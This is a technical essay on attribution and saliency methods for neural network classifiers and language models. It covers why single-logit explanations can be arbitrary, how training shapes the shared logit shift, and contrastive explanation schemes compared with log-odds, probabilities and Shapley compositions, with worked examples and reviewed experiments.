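The case against single logits assumes that two networks with the same predictions should get the same explanation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) made a version of this an axiom in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Their axiom, implementation invariance, requires an attribution method to give identical attributions to two networks if their outputs are equal for all inputs. They reason that attribution means assigning credit for an output to the inputs, and this definition does not mention how the network computes the output. They add that several sets of weights may give a network the same function, and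 training may arrive at any of them depending on where it started. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) similarly argues that without the axiom, attributions may reflect unimportant details of a model's structure rather than its decisions.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, apply a related standard to a network's inputs. They subtracted 1 from every pixel in images of handwritten digits and adjusted a network's first-layer biases to compensate. The original and adjusted networks made identical predictions, and plain gradients gave identical saliency maps for both. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave different maps, as did Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros. They conclude that a method is unreliable if its explanations depend on something that does not contribute to the prediction.

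Implementation invariance does not by itself favor probabilities over logits, though, because it applies to networks with equal outputs, and someone must first choose what counts as the output. Sundararajan and colleagues define a network as a function with values between 0 and 1, which fits a probability but not a logit. By that definition, the original and altered VGG19 are equivalent. If the outputs are the logits, they are not equivalent, and the gradient of a logit satisfies the axiom, as the gradient of any output does.

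The altered VGG19 also computes something different from the original, because it connects the top-left corner of the image to every class unit. Blanking out that corner of the photograph would probably change the "soccer ball" logit much more in the altered network than in the original. A map that highlights the corner therefore describes the "soccer ball" unit correctly, and is misleading only as an explanation of why the network predicted a soccer ball. The connection is the same for all 1,000 classes, so it would be odd to call it evidence for soccer balls.

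*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes a similar dispute about attention weights in language models. Some researchers built very different attention patterns that left a model's predictions almost unchanged, and others replied that whether this matters depends on what an explanation is for. The same seems true of logits. Calling a single logit "meaningless" is too strong for someone studying how a unit works, but most people who look at a saliency map want to know about the prediction, and a single logit can mislead them.

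### What training does to the common shift

A common shift could be anything in principle, but some kinds of training keep it small. The reason lies in the last layer, which computes each logit from a vector of features h and that class's own row of weights:

zᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ

The mean logit over all classes is z̄ = w̄·h + b̄, where w̄ is the mean row and b̄ the mean bias. The predictions determine each logit's difference from this mean, because zᵢ − z̄ equals log pᵢ minus the average log-probability. They therefore leave only z̄ undetermined.

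The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to one row is

∂L/∂wᵢ = (pᵢ − tᵢ) h

where tᵢ is the desired probability. The probabilities sum to one and so do the desired probabilities, so these gradients sum to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent moves each row by a fixed multiple of its gradient. The movements cancel, and w̄ stays exactly where it started. The same is true of b̄. Weight decay, which multiplies the weights by a number slightly below one at each step, shrinks both toward zero.

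The starting value is usually small as well. If the rows start as independent random vectors centered on zero, the mean of 1,000 rows is about 3 percent as long as a typical row.

This limits the logits a network can learn. If the two-bird network starts with all its weights at zero, gradient descent can only produce rows that are exact opposites. It can reach (0, 0.5) for the albatross and (0, −0.5) for the fulmar, but not (1, 1) and (1, 0), which give the same predictions. The beak, which both birds have, then has no effect on either logit. If we add the 998 unrelated classes from the earlier example, the mean row is only (0.002, 0.001). Subtracting it leaves the albatross with (0.998, 0.999), so the beak keeps almost all its weight. We can reasonably interpret a raw logit from such a network as a score for one class compared with the average class.

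Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive the result from a general theory linking symmetries of the loss to quantities that training conserves. When they trained VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the sums of the final layer's weights over the classes followed the exponential decay the theory predicted. The decay can be slow: by their formula, 100 epochs with a learning rate of 0.1, a batch size of 256 and a weight decay of 0.0001 would reduce the sums only to about two thirds of their starting values. With the same settings and a common momentum of 0.9, they would fall to about 2 percent.

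The result also fails for the optimizers that train most language models. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its past gradients. That estimate is smaller for rare tokens than for common ones, so Adam enlarges rare tokens' updates more, and the updates no longer cancel. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) identified this mechanism and measured its effect in models with 125 to 760 million parameters. The mean of the token vectors was 63 to 82 percent as long as the average token vector. Giving every token the same divisor reduced this to 1 to 3 percent. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) tested twelve optimizers and found that six preserve the mean of the token vectors, including plain gradient descent and Muon, and six do not, including Adam and Lion. Muon usually trains only the hidden layers,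 though, while a version of Adam trains the output layer.

A raw logit in a language model can contain a large shift common to all the logits. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, found that the mean logit diverges at high learning rates. They stopped this by subtracting the mean row of the output embedding matrix from every row after each training step, which in exact arithmetic changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. In real training, rounding large logits can change the probabilities. In their example, one logit is 128.5 and ten are 128. The first token's probability should be 0.142, but it becomes 0.091 if low-precision arithmetic rounds 128.5 to 128.

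Some language models train with z-loss, an added penalty on the square of log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) notes that removing the common shift changes this penalty but not the cross-entropy. If the penalty kept log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) at zero for every input, each logit would equal the log-probability, so the predictions would determine it. In practice the penalty is weak, so this holds only approximately.

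Even if w̄ never moves, the shift w̄·h(x) changes during training because the features h change. The last layer sends the gradient Σᵢ (pᵢ − tᵢ) wᵢ back to the features, and adding the same vector to every row wᵢ leaves this gradient unchanged. Training therefore doesn't directly push w̄·h up or down. But as the features become more sensitive to beaks and wings, w̄·h probably does too. When w̄ is small, this should add little to a saliency map, though the studies of training above deal with weights and stability, not saliency maps. The argument makes a large, arbitrary shift unlikely in an image classifier trained by ordinary gradient descent, but it gives little reassurance about a language model trained with Adam.

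### Reading a logit as a density

Srinivas and Fleuret have a different explanation for why logit gradients look sensible. One can treat a classifier's logits as a model of the images themselves by defining a joint probability density of image and class:

p(x, y = i) = exp(zᵢ(x)) / Z

The constant Z makes the total probability equal to one. Bayes' rule then gives back the softmax formula for p(y = i | x), so this definition agrees with everything the classifier predicts. It also gives

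∇log p(x | y = i) = ∇zᵢ

A logit's gradient therefore shows which changes to the pixels would make the image more typical of the class, according to the density implied by the network. It also splits into two parts:

∇z_c = ∇log p(c | x) + ∇log p(x)

The first part comes from the predictions, and the second comes from the implied density of images regardless of class. Adding g to every logit changes only the second part. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the first part, so it doesn't require the implied density to resemble that of real photographs. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the implied density resembles it to some extent anyway, and that this is why logit gradients look meaningful.

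They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an 18-layer ResNet. One version added score matching, which fits the gradient of a log-density to data without computing Z. Another did the reverse, to make the implied density worse. A third penalized the length of the logit gradients. To judge the densities, they started from random inputs, followed the gradient of a class's logit, and had a separately trained classifier label the resulting images. The GAN-test score is the share of these images that the classifier assigned to the intended class.

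| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | GAN-test score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

They also tested the gradient maps by replacing the pixels each map ranked least relevant with the image's mean value and measuring how much accuracy the network kept. The maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalized networks did best, and the anti-score-matched network's did worst. The order was similar when they used all four networks' maps to choose which pixels to replace in the ordinary network's inputs. In that test, the score-matched and gradient-penalized networks' maps did better than the ordinary network's own.

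That last result supports the density explanation but also raises a doubt about the test. A map computed from one network cannot show what is peculiar to another, so if such a map still does better, the test may mostly measure whether a map finds the object in the photograph.

The experiment has other weaknesses as an account of ordinary networks. The gradient penalty had the highest GAN-test score even though it was not designed to fit a density, so smoother gradients may matter more than a better density. The score also depends heavily on the settings, ranging from 0.97 to 85.64 percent across 20 settings for score matching, 7 of which scored below ordinary training. The ordinary network's implied density was not very realistic, since it gave noisy images a higher density than real ones. The four networks also differ in accuracy, and therefore in their predictions, so comparing them does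 not isolate the common shift. A cleaner test would keep the probabilities fixed and change only g.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid explanations based on logit gradients or, if they must use them, to choose a network trained with score matching or the gradient penalty. They also recommend that pixel-removal tests measure the change in probability or accuracy. A change in a logit measures how much less typical the altered image is under the implied density, and an image can become less typical without its classification changing.

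### What this means for class images

On the density reading, an image that maximizes a class's logit is the most typical member of that class under the network's implied density. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that such images may be of limited use for understanding how a classifier tells classes apart. The albatross example fits this conclusion.

The split gradient has the same form as the one Nguyen and colleagues used to draw realistic images, but it uses the network's own implied density instead of a separate model of natural images. That density is a much poorer guide to what photographs look like, which may partly explain why tools such as MACO need to restrict the image so strongly. The density also depends on g, so two networks with identical predictions can produce different pictures of an albatross.

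### Loss gradients can mislead too

The loss and its gradient don't depend on g, but Srinivas and Fleuret warn in an appendix against explaining the loss instead. Adding a tiny, rapid ripple ε sin(mx) to the loss, where x is a pixel value, changes the loss by at most ε but can change its derivative by as much as mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while the derivative can change by 10. Loss gradients are especially fragile when the network is confident and correct, because they are then close to zero and small irregularities from training can dominate them.

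Unlike a common shift, the ripple does change the loss, but only slightly. It also affects any explanation that relies on the gradient at a single point, whether the target is a logit, a probability or the loss. Methods that remove part of an image and measure the change in the loss are much less affected, because a ripple of height 0.001 can change their result by at most 0.002.

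## Explaining one class against the others

Subtracting one logit from another cancels any common shift, so one remedy for the arbitrariness of single logits is to explain a class by comparing it with its rivals. With more than two classes, someone has to decide how much each rival counts. Researchers have mostly used three versions:

- the mean contrast, which subtracts the average over all rivals;
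- the strongest-rival contrast, which subtracts only the rival with the highest logit;
- the weighted contrast, which subtracts an average of the rivals weighted by their probabilities.

Write E_c for the score that an explanation method gives a feature or pixel when the target is the logit of class c, and let r run over the rivals only. The weighted contrast for class c is

W_c = E_c − Σᵣ αᵣ Eᵣ

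αᵣ = pᵣ / (1 − p_c)

The weight αᵣ is rival r's share of the probability that class c does not have. The mean contrast gives each of the n − 1 rivals a weight of 1/(n − 1), and the strongest-rival contrast gives the strongest rival a weight of 1 and the others 0. Adding g to every logit adds ∇g to every gradient. Because the weights add up to 1 in every version, E_c and the average subtracted from it change equally, and the contrast stays the same. The αᵣ do not change either, because they depend only on the probabilities, which stay the same when g is added to every logit.

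In the running example, with logits (2, 1, 0), suppose a feature raises the three logits at rates of 3, 3 and 0. The second class has 73 percent of the rivals' probability and the third has 27 percent, so the scores for the first class are:

| Score | Calculation | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | 3 | 3 | How much does the feature raise this unit? |
| Mean contrast | 3 − (3 + 0)/2 | 1.5 | How much does it favor the class over an average rival? |
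| Strongest-rival contrast | 3 − 3 | 0 | How much does it favor the class over the runner-up? |
| Weighted contrast | 3 − 0.73 × 3 − 0.27 × 0 | 0.81 | How much does it favor the class over its rivals, counting each by its probability? |

All four numbers are correct. The feature does not separate the first class from the second, but it counts heavily against the third. The weighted contrast equals the mean contrast when all the rivals are equally probable and approaches the strongest-rival contrast when one rival has nearly all the remaining probability.

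### Log-odds, log-probability and probability

The weighted contrast may look like one more arbitrary choice of weights, but for gradients it is what one gets by explaining the log-odds. The probability of all the rivals together is 1 − p_c, so the softmax denominators cancel:

log(p_c / (1 − p_c)) = z_c − log Σᵣ exp(zᵣ)

The derivative of the last term with respect to a rival's logit is that rival's share of the sum, αᵣ. Therefore

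∇log(p_c / (1 − p_c)) = ∇z_c − Σᵣ αᵣ ∇zᵣ = W_c

The gradient of the log-probability is ∇z_c minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients, including the class's own. Collecting the terms for class c leaves (1 − p_c)∇z_c − Σᵣ pᵣ ∇zᵣ, and since pᵣ = (1 − p_c)αᵣ,

∇log p_c = (1 − p_c) W_c

∇p_c = p_c (1 − p_c) W_c

For the feature above, the rates are 0.81 for the log-odds, 0.27 for the log-probability and 0.18 for the probability.

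On any one input, p_c is the same number for every pixel, so the three gradient maps differ only in overall scale. For a gradient map of one photograph, it therefore matters only whether the target is the raw logit or one of the other three. Someone who explains a probability this way is already using the weighted contrast.

*ECSEL* (2026), which introduces a classifier built from explicit equations, states the same relation as a condition. A feature raises a class's probability only if its effect on that class's logit exceeds the probability-weighted average of its effects on all the logits. In the example, that average is 2.73, only slightly below the feature's effect of 3 on the first logit, so its large effect on the logit becomes a small effect on the probability.

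The scale matters when someone compares or adds up explanations from different inputs. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.999, the gradient of the log-probability is a thousandth of the gradient of the log-odds. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) discusses this for methods that trace a language model's answer back to its training documents, where cross-entropy can suppress the signal from tokens the model predicts confidently and the log-odds can preserve it.

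The identity also holds only for gradients at a single input. Suppose the logits respond linearly to the feature, and we remove it by reducing its value from 1 to 0. The logits change from (2, 1, 0) to (−1, −2, 0). The log-odds of the first class fall by 1.81, its log-probability by 1.00 and its probability by 0.42. These decreases are in different proportions from the gradients. All three targets still rank single removals from the same input in the same order, because each rises whenever the others do. When the target is a probability, the rivals' weights change along the path that Integrated Gradients follows from the baseline to the image, so its result uses weights averaged over the path instead of the weights at the image.

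### Earlier ways of subtracting the rivals

The mean contrast goes back at least to DeepLIFT, a method that compares an input with a neutral reference and passes the difference in each unit's activity back to the input features. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early paper on DeepLIFT, subtracts the average weight over all classes, so a unit that adds equally to every logit scores zero.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, apply the same correction to contributions instead of weights. Separately, they avoid explaining probabilities directly because an input's contribution to a probability can fall even when the input grows. Suppose a sigmoid unit receives x₁ + x₂ and the reference for both is zero. If x₁ is 50 and x₂ is 0, the output is almost exactly 1, and x₁ gets a contribution of 0.5. If both are 100, the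 output is still almost 1, and each gets 0.25, although x₁ has doubled. Explaining the logit avoids this, and subtracting the mean contribution across classes then accounts for softmax. Their mean includes the class being explained, which only multiplies the mean contrast by (n − 1)/n.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with a value at the output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer, so that the credit given to the inputs adds up to the starting value. According to *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), GPT-2's logit for the token of interest is around −100, so without a correction LRP would mostly distribute an arbitrary offset. The paper subtracts the mean logit over the vocabulary or, where there is a natural alternative token, uses the difference between the two tokens' logits.

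In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) found that LRP maps for different classes in image classifiers were almost identical, even for classes chosen at random. For photographs containing a zebra and an elephant, the "zebra" and "elephant" maps both showed both animals. Their contrastive version spreads the zebra's score evenly over all the other classes to compute a second map for "everything except zebra". It then subtracts this map from the first and keeps only the positive values. These maps separated the zebra from the elephant, but Gu and colleagues acknowledge that similar classes still got similar maps.

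Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, attribute the problem to weighting the other classes equally. They argue that an elephant in the picture should count more against "zebra" than a class that isn't there. They start LRP from the derivatives of the softmax probability, which are the weights of the weighted contrast multiplied by a constant. In their "spider web" example, this removed almost all of the spider from the map. The method did poorly when the object filled the whole image or was only a minor part of it, as in a picture labeled "chocolate sauce". They attribute the failures on minor objects to other classes overwhelming the target class.

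### Testing the weighted contrast

Wang and Wang turned the weighted contrast into a general procedure for gradient-based methods. They begin with a linear classifier, where a shift common to all classes can change a feature's usual attribution (its weight times its value) but not a contrast between classes. They argue that this extends to deep networks because the last layer is linear and all classes share the layers below it. An explanation that starts from one logit uses only that class's weights in the last layer.

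In their main example, a network gave a photograph of a seabird a probability of 0.731 of being a northern fulmar and 0.221 of being a black-footed albatross. Grad-CAM maps of the two logits both highlighted the bird. Wang and Wang then blurred every pixel with a negative score for "albatross", which should have raised the albatross's probability. Instead it fell to 0.013, and the fulmar's rose to 0.953. When they used the weighted contrast to choose which pixels to blur, the albatross's probability rose to 0.835 and the fulmar's fell to 0.002. They explain that most of the bird's features are evidence for both classes but stronger evidence for the fulmar, so preserving them raises the fulmar's probability.

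Wang and Wang also ran two larger experiments. The first used nine networks and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They changed every pixel by a tiny amount, up or down according to the sign of its score, to see which explanation most increased the network's confidence in the target class. The weighted contrast raised the probability and accuracy more than the raw logit gradient or the other two contrasts did. Changes in the logit did not track changes in probability or accuracy.

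The second experiment used photographs of birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars, and kept only images whose second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. Wang and Wang preserved the pixels with positive scores for a class and blurred or masked the rest, then did the same with the negative pixels. They measured the class's share of the top two classes' combined probability, which should rise when the positive pixels remain and fall when the negative pixels remain. The weighted maps did better on all five datasets.

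Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the work with their own code. The table gives the Grad-CAM results for the bird photographs with blurring. Before blurring, the top two classes had relative probabilities of 0.710 and 0.290 in the original experiment and 0.712 and 0.288 in the reproduction.

| Class explained, pixels kept | Original, logit map | Original, weighted map | Reproduction, logit map | Reproduction, weighted map |
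|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top class, positive | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Second class, positive | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Top class, negative | 0.440 | 0.248 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second class, negative | 0.418 | 0.137 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The agreement is close, especially since Eriksson and colleagues blurred the same number of pixels for both kinds of map, so that neither could gain by marking a larger area. The pixel-changing experiment gave similar results.

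Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce the heatmaps. In their logit maps, the negative areas were much larger than the positive ones, whereas the original paper reports the opposite. They suspect that the two teams drew the maps differently, but the original paper doesn't describe its procedure. They also found that the original paper gives the limit on pixel changes as 0.001 when 0.003 was used, contains an error in the equation that enforces the limit, and mislabels the bird in the albatross example.

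More seriously, they object that every experiment uses the class's probability to evaluate the explanations, which should favor a method that starts from the probability over one that starts from the logit. This objection is nearly decisive for the pixel-changing experiment. When every pixel may change by at most a tiny amount, following the sign of the probability's gradient is by definition the best first-order way to raise the probability, so the experiment mostly confirms what calculus already implies. The blurring experiment is a better test, because a gradient describes tiny changes and needn't predict what happens when large areas disappear. But this experiment also measures only how the network divides probability between two classes, so it can't show that the weighted contrast better explains what drives a single unit.

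Wang and Wang's conclusion is more moderate than their title suggests. They find that logit maps locate the object better and probability maps show contrasts better, and they advise choosing between them case by case. They name Captum and TorchRay among the explanation libraries where people confuse the two, and warn that this inconsistency could be "fatal" when people evaluate or apply explanations.

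### When the contrast makes little difference

In the bird photographs, the mean contrast looked almost the same as the raw Grad-CAM map. Wang and Wang attribute this to positive and negative effects that cancel among the 199 rivals. The similarity also fits the earlier finding that ordinary gradient descent keeps the mean of the last layer's weights small, which leaves little to subtract. The strongest-rival contrast produced maps for the top two classes that were exact negatives of each other, since each class was the other's strongest rival, and these maps left out the third class. Only the weighted contrast showed that, in one photograph, a bird's head counted for "groove-billed ani", the top class, but counted even more for "shiny cowbird", the third.

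The weighted contrast also loses most of its effect when the network is confident. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the blurring experiment on images whose second class had a probability below 0.1 and whose top class averaged 0.985. Keeping the positive pixels gave 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the weighted map. The difference was larger when keeping the negative pixels, which gave 0.442 and 0.351. They suggest that the remaining probability is spread over many other classes whose maps cancel out, and also mention that the softmax derivatives shrink toward zero. The first explanation is better, because shrinking derivatives change only the scale of the map.

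They also tried the method on other explainers and networks. It worked well with XGradCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM. With FullGrad, which adds contributions from the network's biases, the maps were negative everywhere until they were normalized. In a vision transformer, most Grad-CAM maps had no visible relation to the image, with or without the contrast, although an attention-based method did better.

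*DiffGradCAM* (2025) applies Grad-CAM to the class's logit minus a baseline computed from the rival classes' logits. Options for the baseline include their mean and their LogSumExp, which makes the target the class's log-odds. The paper recommends the mean when no single rival dominates and LogSumExp when one does. But LogSumExp already weights the rivals almost equally when their logits are close, so the mean seems unnecessary.

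### Choosing a single rival

A user can compare a class with one chosen rival instead of averaging over rivals. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* uses ContrastiveCAMs to show where an image favors one class over a particular competitor. It uses them to train networks to rely on objects instead of backgrounds. Penalizing a single-logit map would achieve little because of the common shift.

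*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* gives an example with two pink wading birds. Grad-CAM for "spoonbill" highlights the body, while the map for "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?" highlights the neck, which is longer and S-shaped in flamingos. To make the second map, the method gives Grad-CAM the gradient of the loss computed with "flamingo" as the correct label. By the identity above, this gradient is the weighted contrast for "flamingo" with the sign reversed and the scale changed. It matches the gradient of the spoonbill logit minus the flamingo logit only if the spoonbill has nearly all the remaining probability. If a third bird were also likely, it would affect the map too.

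Changing the comparison class often makes no visible difference to the map. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the paper computed maps against all 999 other ImageNet classes, and most highlighted the dog's face, so the map against "golf ball" looks much like the one against "minibus". The map was more specific only when the other class was similar. Against "boxer", another breed of dog, it highlighted the snout.

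Comparing the predicted word with a single alternative is more useful in language models, because predicting a word involves several decisions at once. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) use the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary methods usually attribute the prediction mostly to the word just before it. In this example that word is "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing". The word "dog" explains why GPT-2 prefers "barking" to "crying", and "stop" explains why it prefers "barking" to "walking".

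Yin and Neubig adapted three methods by replacing the predicted token's output with the difference between that output and an alternative token's. The first method takes the size of the gradient for each input word, the second multiplies the gradient by the word's embedding, and the third erases the word and measures how much the output changes. They tested the methods on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". Grammar rules identify the word that should decide between the two, here "teenagers". In GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the contrastive versions generally ranked that word higher than the ordinary versions did, and the ordinary versions did not always beat random scores. The advantage tended to be larger when the deciding word was farther from the prediction. The test assumes that the models use the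 same word a grammarian would, which is plausible but not certain.

They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, collecting 4,000 judgments. The students were right 61.4 percent of the time without an explanation. With gradient times embedding, accuracy was 64.0 percent for the ordinary version and 65.6 percent for the contrastive one. With erasure, it was 63.1 and 64.6 percent. These gains are small, given that the contrastive explanations were about the same two words the students had to choose between. For erasure, the students rated 46.5 percent of the ordinary explanations useful and 64.9 percent of the contrastive ones, a larger difference than in accuracy.

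Explaining one word against many alternatives can show what kinds of evidence a model uses. Yin and Neubig computed explanations for a set of common words, each against 10,000 other words, and grouped the alternatives whose explanations were similar. When the target was "he", one group contained "she", "her", "hers" and "herself". GPT-2 apparently relies on similar context words to rule out all the female pronouns.

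### Explaining several plausible classes together

When several classes are plausible, averaging over rivals can mix the question of which object the label refers to with the question of what that object is. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) discusses a photograph with a cello on the right and a guitar on the left. A ResNet-50 gave "cello" a probability of 0.839, "acoustic guitar" 0.081, "banjo" 0.036, "violin" 0.021 and "electric guitar" 0.008. The weighted contrast for "cello" would put half of its weight on "acoustic guitar" and only 13 percent on "violin", although "violin" is the rival label for the same object.

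Their method first groups classes that the network tends to confuse into clusters. It runs the network on the training images, lists the most probable classes for each, and clusters those that often appear together. A cluster's logit is the LogSumExp of its members' logits, so its probability is the sum of theirs. One map contrasts each cluster with the others, and further maps contrast the classes within a cluster. In the photograph, the first step separates the two instruments. In the second, the bottom of the body supports "cello" over "violin", and the middle of the strings supports "violin".

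Xie and colleagues tested the maps by deleting pixels in order of importance and checking whether probability moved from the class to its rivals in the same cluster. For Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50, separate maps for each class scored 0.0075 (lower is better), a single contrast with all the other top classes scored 0.0072, and the two-stage method scored 0.0058. This test favors the two-stage method because it measures the same within-cluster contrast that the second stage computes.

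The difference was larger in a study with people. Participants matched two heatmaps to two easily confused labels, so guessing would be right half the time. Among 60 postgraduate students in a machine learning course, accuracy was 45 percent with separate maps, 57 percent with an earlier contrastive method and 83 percent with the two-stage method. Among 60 first-year undergraduates, it was 40, 51 and 75 percent. These results are good evidence that people can't tell from separate maps what distinguishes similar classes, but weaker evidence that participants understood the network better with the two-stage method, because a map can be easy to match with a label without reflecting how the network decides.

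### Treating the probabilities as one object

Another approach explains the whole list of class probabilities instead of reducing it to one number. The Shapley value, from game theory, credits each feature with its average effect on the output over all possible orders of adding the features. It needs a single output, so people usually apply it to each class separately. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues, 2024) extends it to all the probabilities together.

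They borrow methods that geologists and chemists use for compositions, such as the proportions of minerals in a rock, where only the ratios carry information. To add two compositions, one multiplies them entry by entry and rescales the result to sum to one. For softmax outputs, this is the same as adding the logits, and a common shift disappears in the rescaling. With three classes, two coordinates describe the whole prediction:

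u₁ = (1/√2) log(p₁ / p₂)

u₂ = √(2/3) log(√(p₁p₂) / p₃)

A feature that adds (3, 3, 0) to the logits moves the prediction by 0 along the first coordinate and 2.45 along the second. It favors the first two classes over the third but doesn't affect the choice between them. No single number in the earlier table shows both effects.

Noé and colleagues prove that their version is the only one with the three properties that define the ordinary Shapley value, restated for compositions: linearity, equal credit for features with equal effects, and contributions that add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. They demonstrate it on a classifier that sorts irises into three species. For one flower, petal width and petal length had the largest effects, with magnitudes of 1.27 and 1.02, compared with 0.36 for sepal width and 0.28 for sepal length.

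To summarize a feature's effect on one class, they project its composition onto a direction that favors that class and counts equally against all the others. This projection equals the mean contrast up to a constant factor. In the iris example, the projection of petal length on the species *virginica* was about 0.01, from which they conclude that petal length had little influence on that species' probability. A small projection doesn't support that conclusion, because a feature that adds (3, −3, 0) to three equal logits has a projection of zero on the third class but lowers that class's probability from 0.33 to 0.05.

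The method is also difficult to use on large problems. A single plot can show at most four classes, so with more classes, the user has to choose which groups to compare. The amount of computation grows with the number of features. The estimation procedure also assumes the features are independent. Noé and colleagues present their small experiments as proofs of concept.

### Dependence on rivals and shared evidence

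A contrast depends on the other classes, so it can change even when nothing about the class's own unit has changed. If the second logit in the running example rises from 1 to 2, the weighted contrast for the feature with effects (3, 3, 0) falls from 0.81 to 0.36. If the classifier had no second class, the contrast would be 3. In all three cases, the feature raises the first logit at the same rate. A contrast therefore removes the arbitrary common shift but keeps the coupling between outputs. Someone who reads it as the feature's support for the class alone will mistake a change in the other classes for a change in that support.

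An explanation of one class against the others depends on those other classes. This is appropriate when explaining why the network made its prediction, because the prediction depends on them too. It is a drawback when comparing networks with different sets of classes, or when following one output unit through training while the others are also changing.

Contrasts also hide evidence that the compared classes share. Suppose a network recognizes both albatrosses and fulmars partly by the sea behind them. If the sea raises both logits equally, it cancels out of the contrast between them, and an engineer checking whether the network relies on backgrounds would miss it. The raw logit map would show the sea, but it could also show evidence that changes every logit equally and so doesn't affect the prediction.

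Contrasting clusters partly avoids this dilemma. If the first two classes in the running example form a cluster, the feature with effects (3, 3, 0) has a contrast of 3 between the cluster and the third class, and 0 within the cluster. A common shift changes neither number, and together they show that the feature is evidence shared by the first two classes. For the seabirds, contrasting the cluster with all other classes would make the sea reappear in the explanation, unless the network also associates the sea with those other classes.

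Contrasts also can't show whether a feature supports one class or suppresses another. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) attributes the difference between two logits to concepts, which are recurring patterns that it extracts automatically from a network's internal features. It presents this as a way to learn whether a concept supports or suppresses one class, the other or both. The sign of the score shows which class the concept favors, but a score of 3 could come from effects of (3, 0) or (0, −3) on the two logits. Telling these cases apart requires looking at each logit separately. In a network with only these two classes, however, the cases differ only by an equal shift in both logits, so the predictions are the same.

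## When the choice of target changes the ranking of causes

For a single input, a class's log-odds, log-probability and probability give the same ranking of gradients and the same ranking of single removals. The order can change when a method combines measurements from several inputs, such as points on a path, different subsets of features or different prompts. A small change in log-odds changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much, a factor of 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0003 when p is 0.9997.

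Adding up gradients from different tokens is enough to change the ranking of causes. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* shows that cross-entropy multiplies each token's log-odds gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose one cause changes the log-odds by 5 on a token with a probability of 0.999, and another changes them by 1 on a token with a probability of 0.5. The first cause ranks higher when the target is log-odds (5 versus 1), but the second ranks higher when it is cross-entropy (0.005 versus 0.5).

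### Two features that hide each other

Suppose two features, A and B, each add 4 to the log-odds of a class, which are 0 without them.

| Features present | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either one | 4 | 0.982 |
| Both | 8 | 0.9997 |

Removing either feature from the full input lowers the probability by about 0.018, but removing both lowers it by about 0.5. Someone who tested the features separately and added the results would conclude that together they account for less than 0.04. The probability has saturated, meaning it is so close to 1 that further evidence can hardly raise it. The features are also redundant for the probability, because either one alone keeps it at 98 percent. In log-odds, each feature adds 4 whether or not the other is present.

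The 0.018 change in probability correctly shows that the prediction would survive without A, but it is a poor measure of what made the network so confident. The log-odds have the opposite weakness, since a third feature that added 4 would get as much credit as A even though it would raise the probability only from 0.9997 to 0.999994.

Each feature's credit also depends on how one measures it. The table assumes that each feature's value goes from 0 to 1 and that the log-odds rise in proportion.

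| Measurement | Credit in probability | Credit in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the full input, times the feature's value | 0.0013 | 4 |
| Removing the feature from the full input | 0.018 | 4 |
| Adding the feature when neither is present | 0.482 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.250 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 0.250 | 4 |

Curvature makes the first two rows of the table differ, but a plain gradient and a removal can rank causes differently even in a linear model. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of $100,000 in an investment that returns 1.05 times its value and $1,000 in one that returns 10 times its value. The gradient is higher for the second investment, so an extra dollar should go there. But removing the first would reduce the final capital by $105,000, and removing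 the second by only $10,000.

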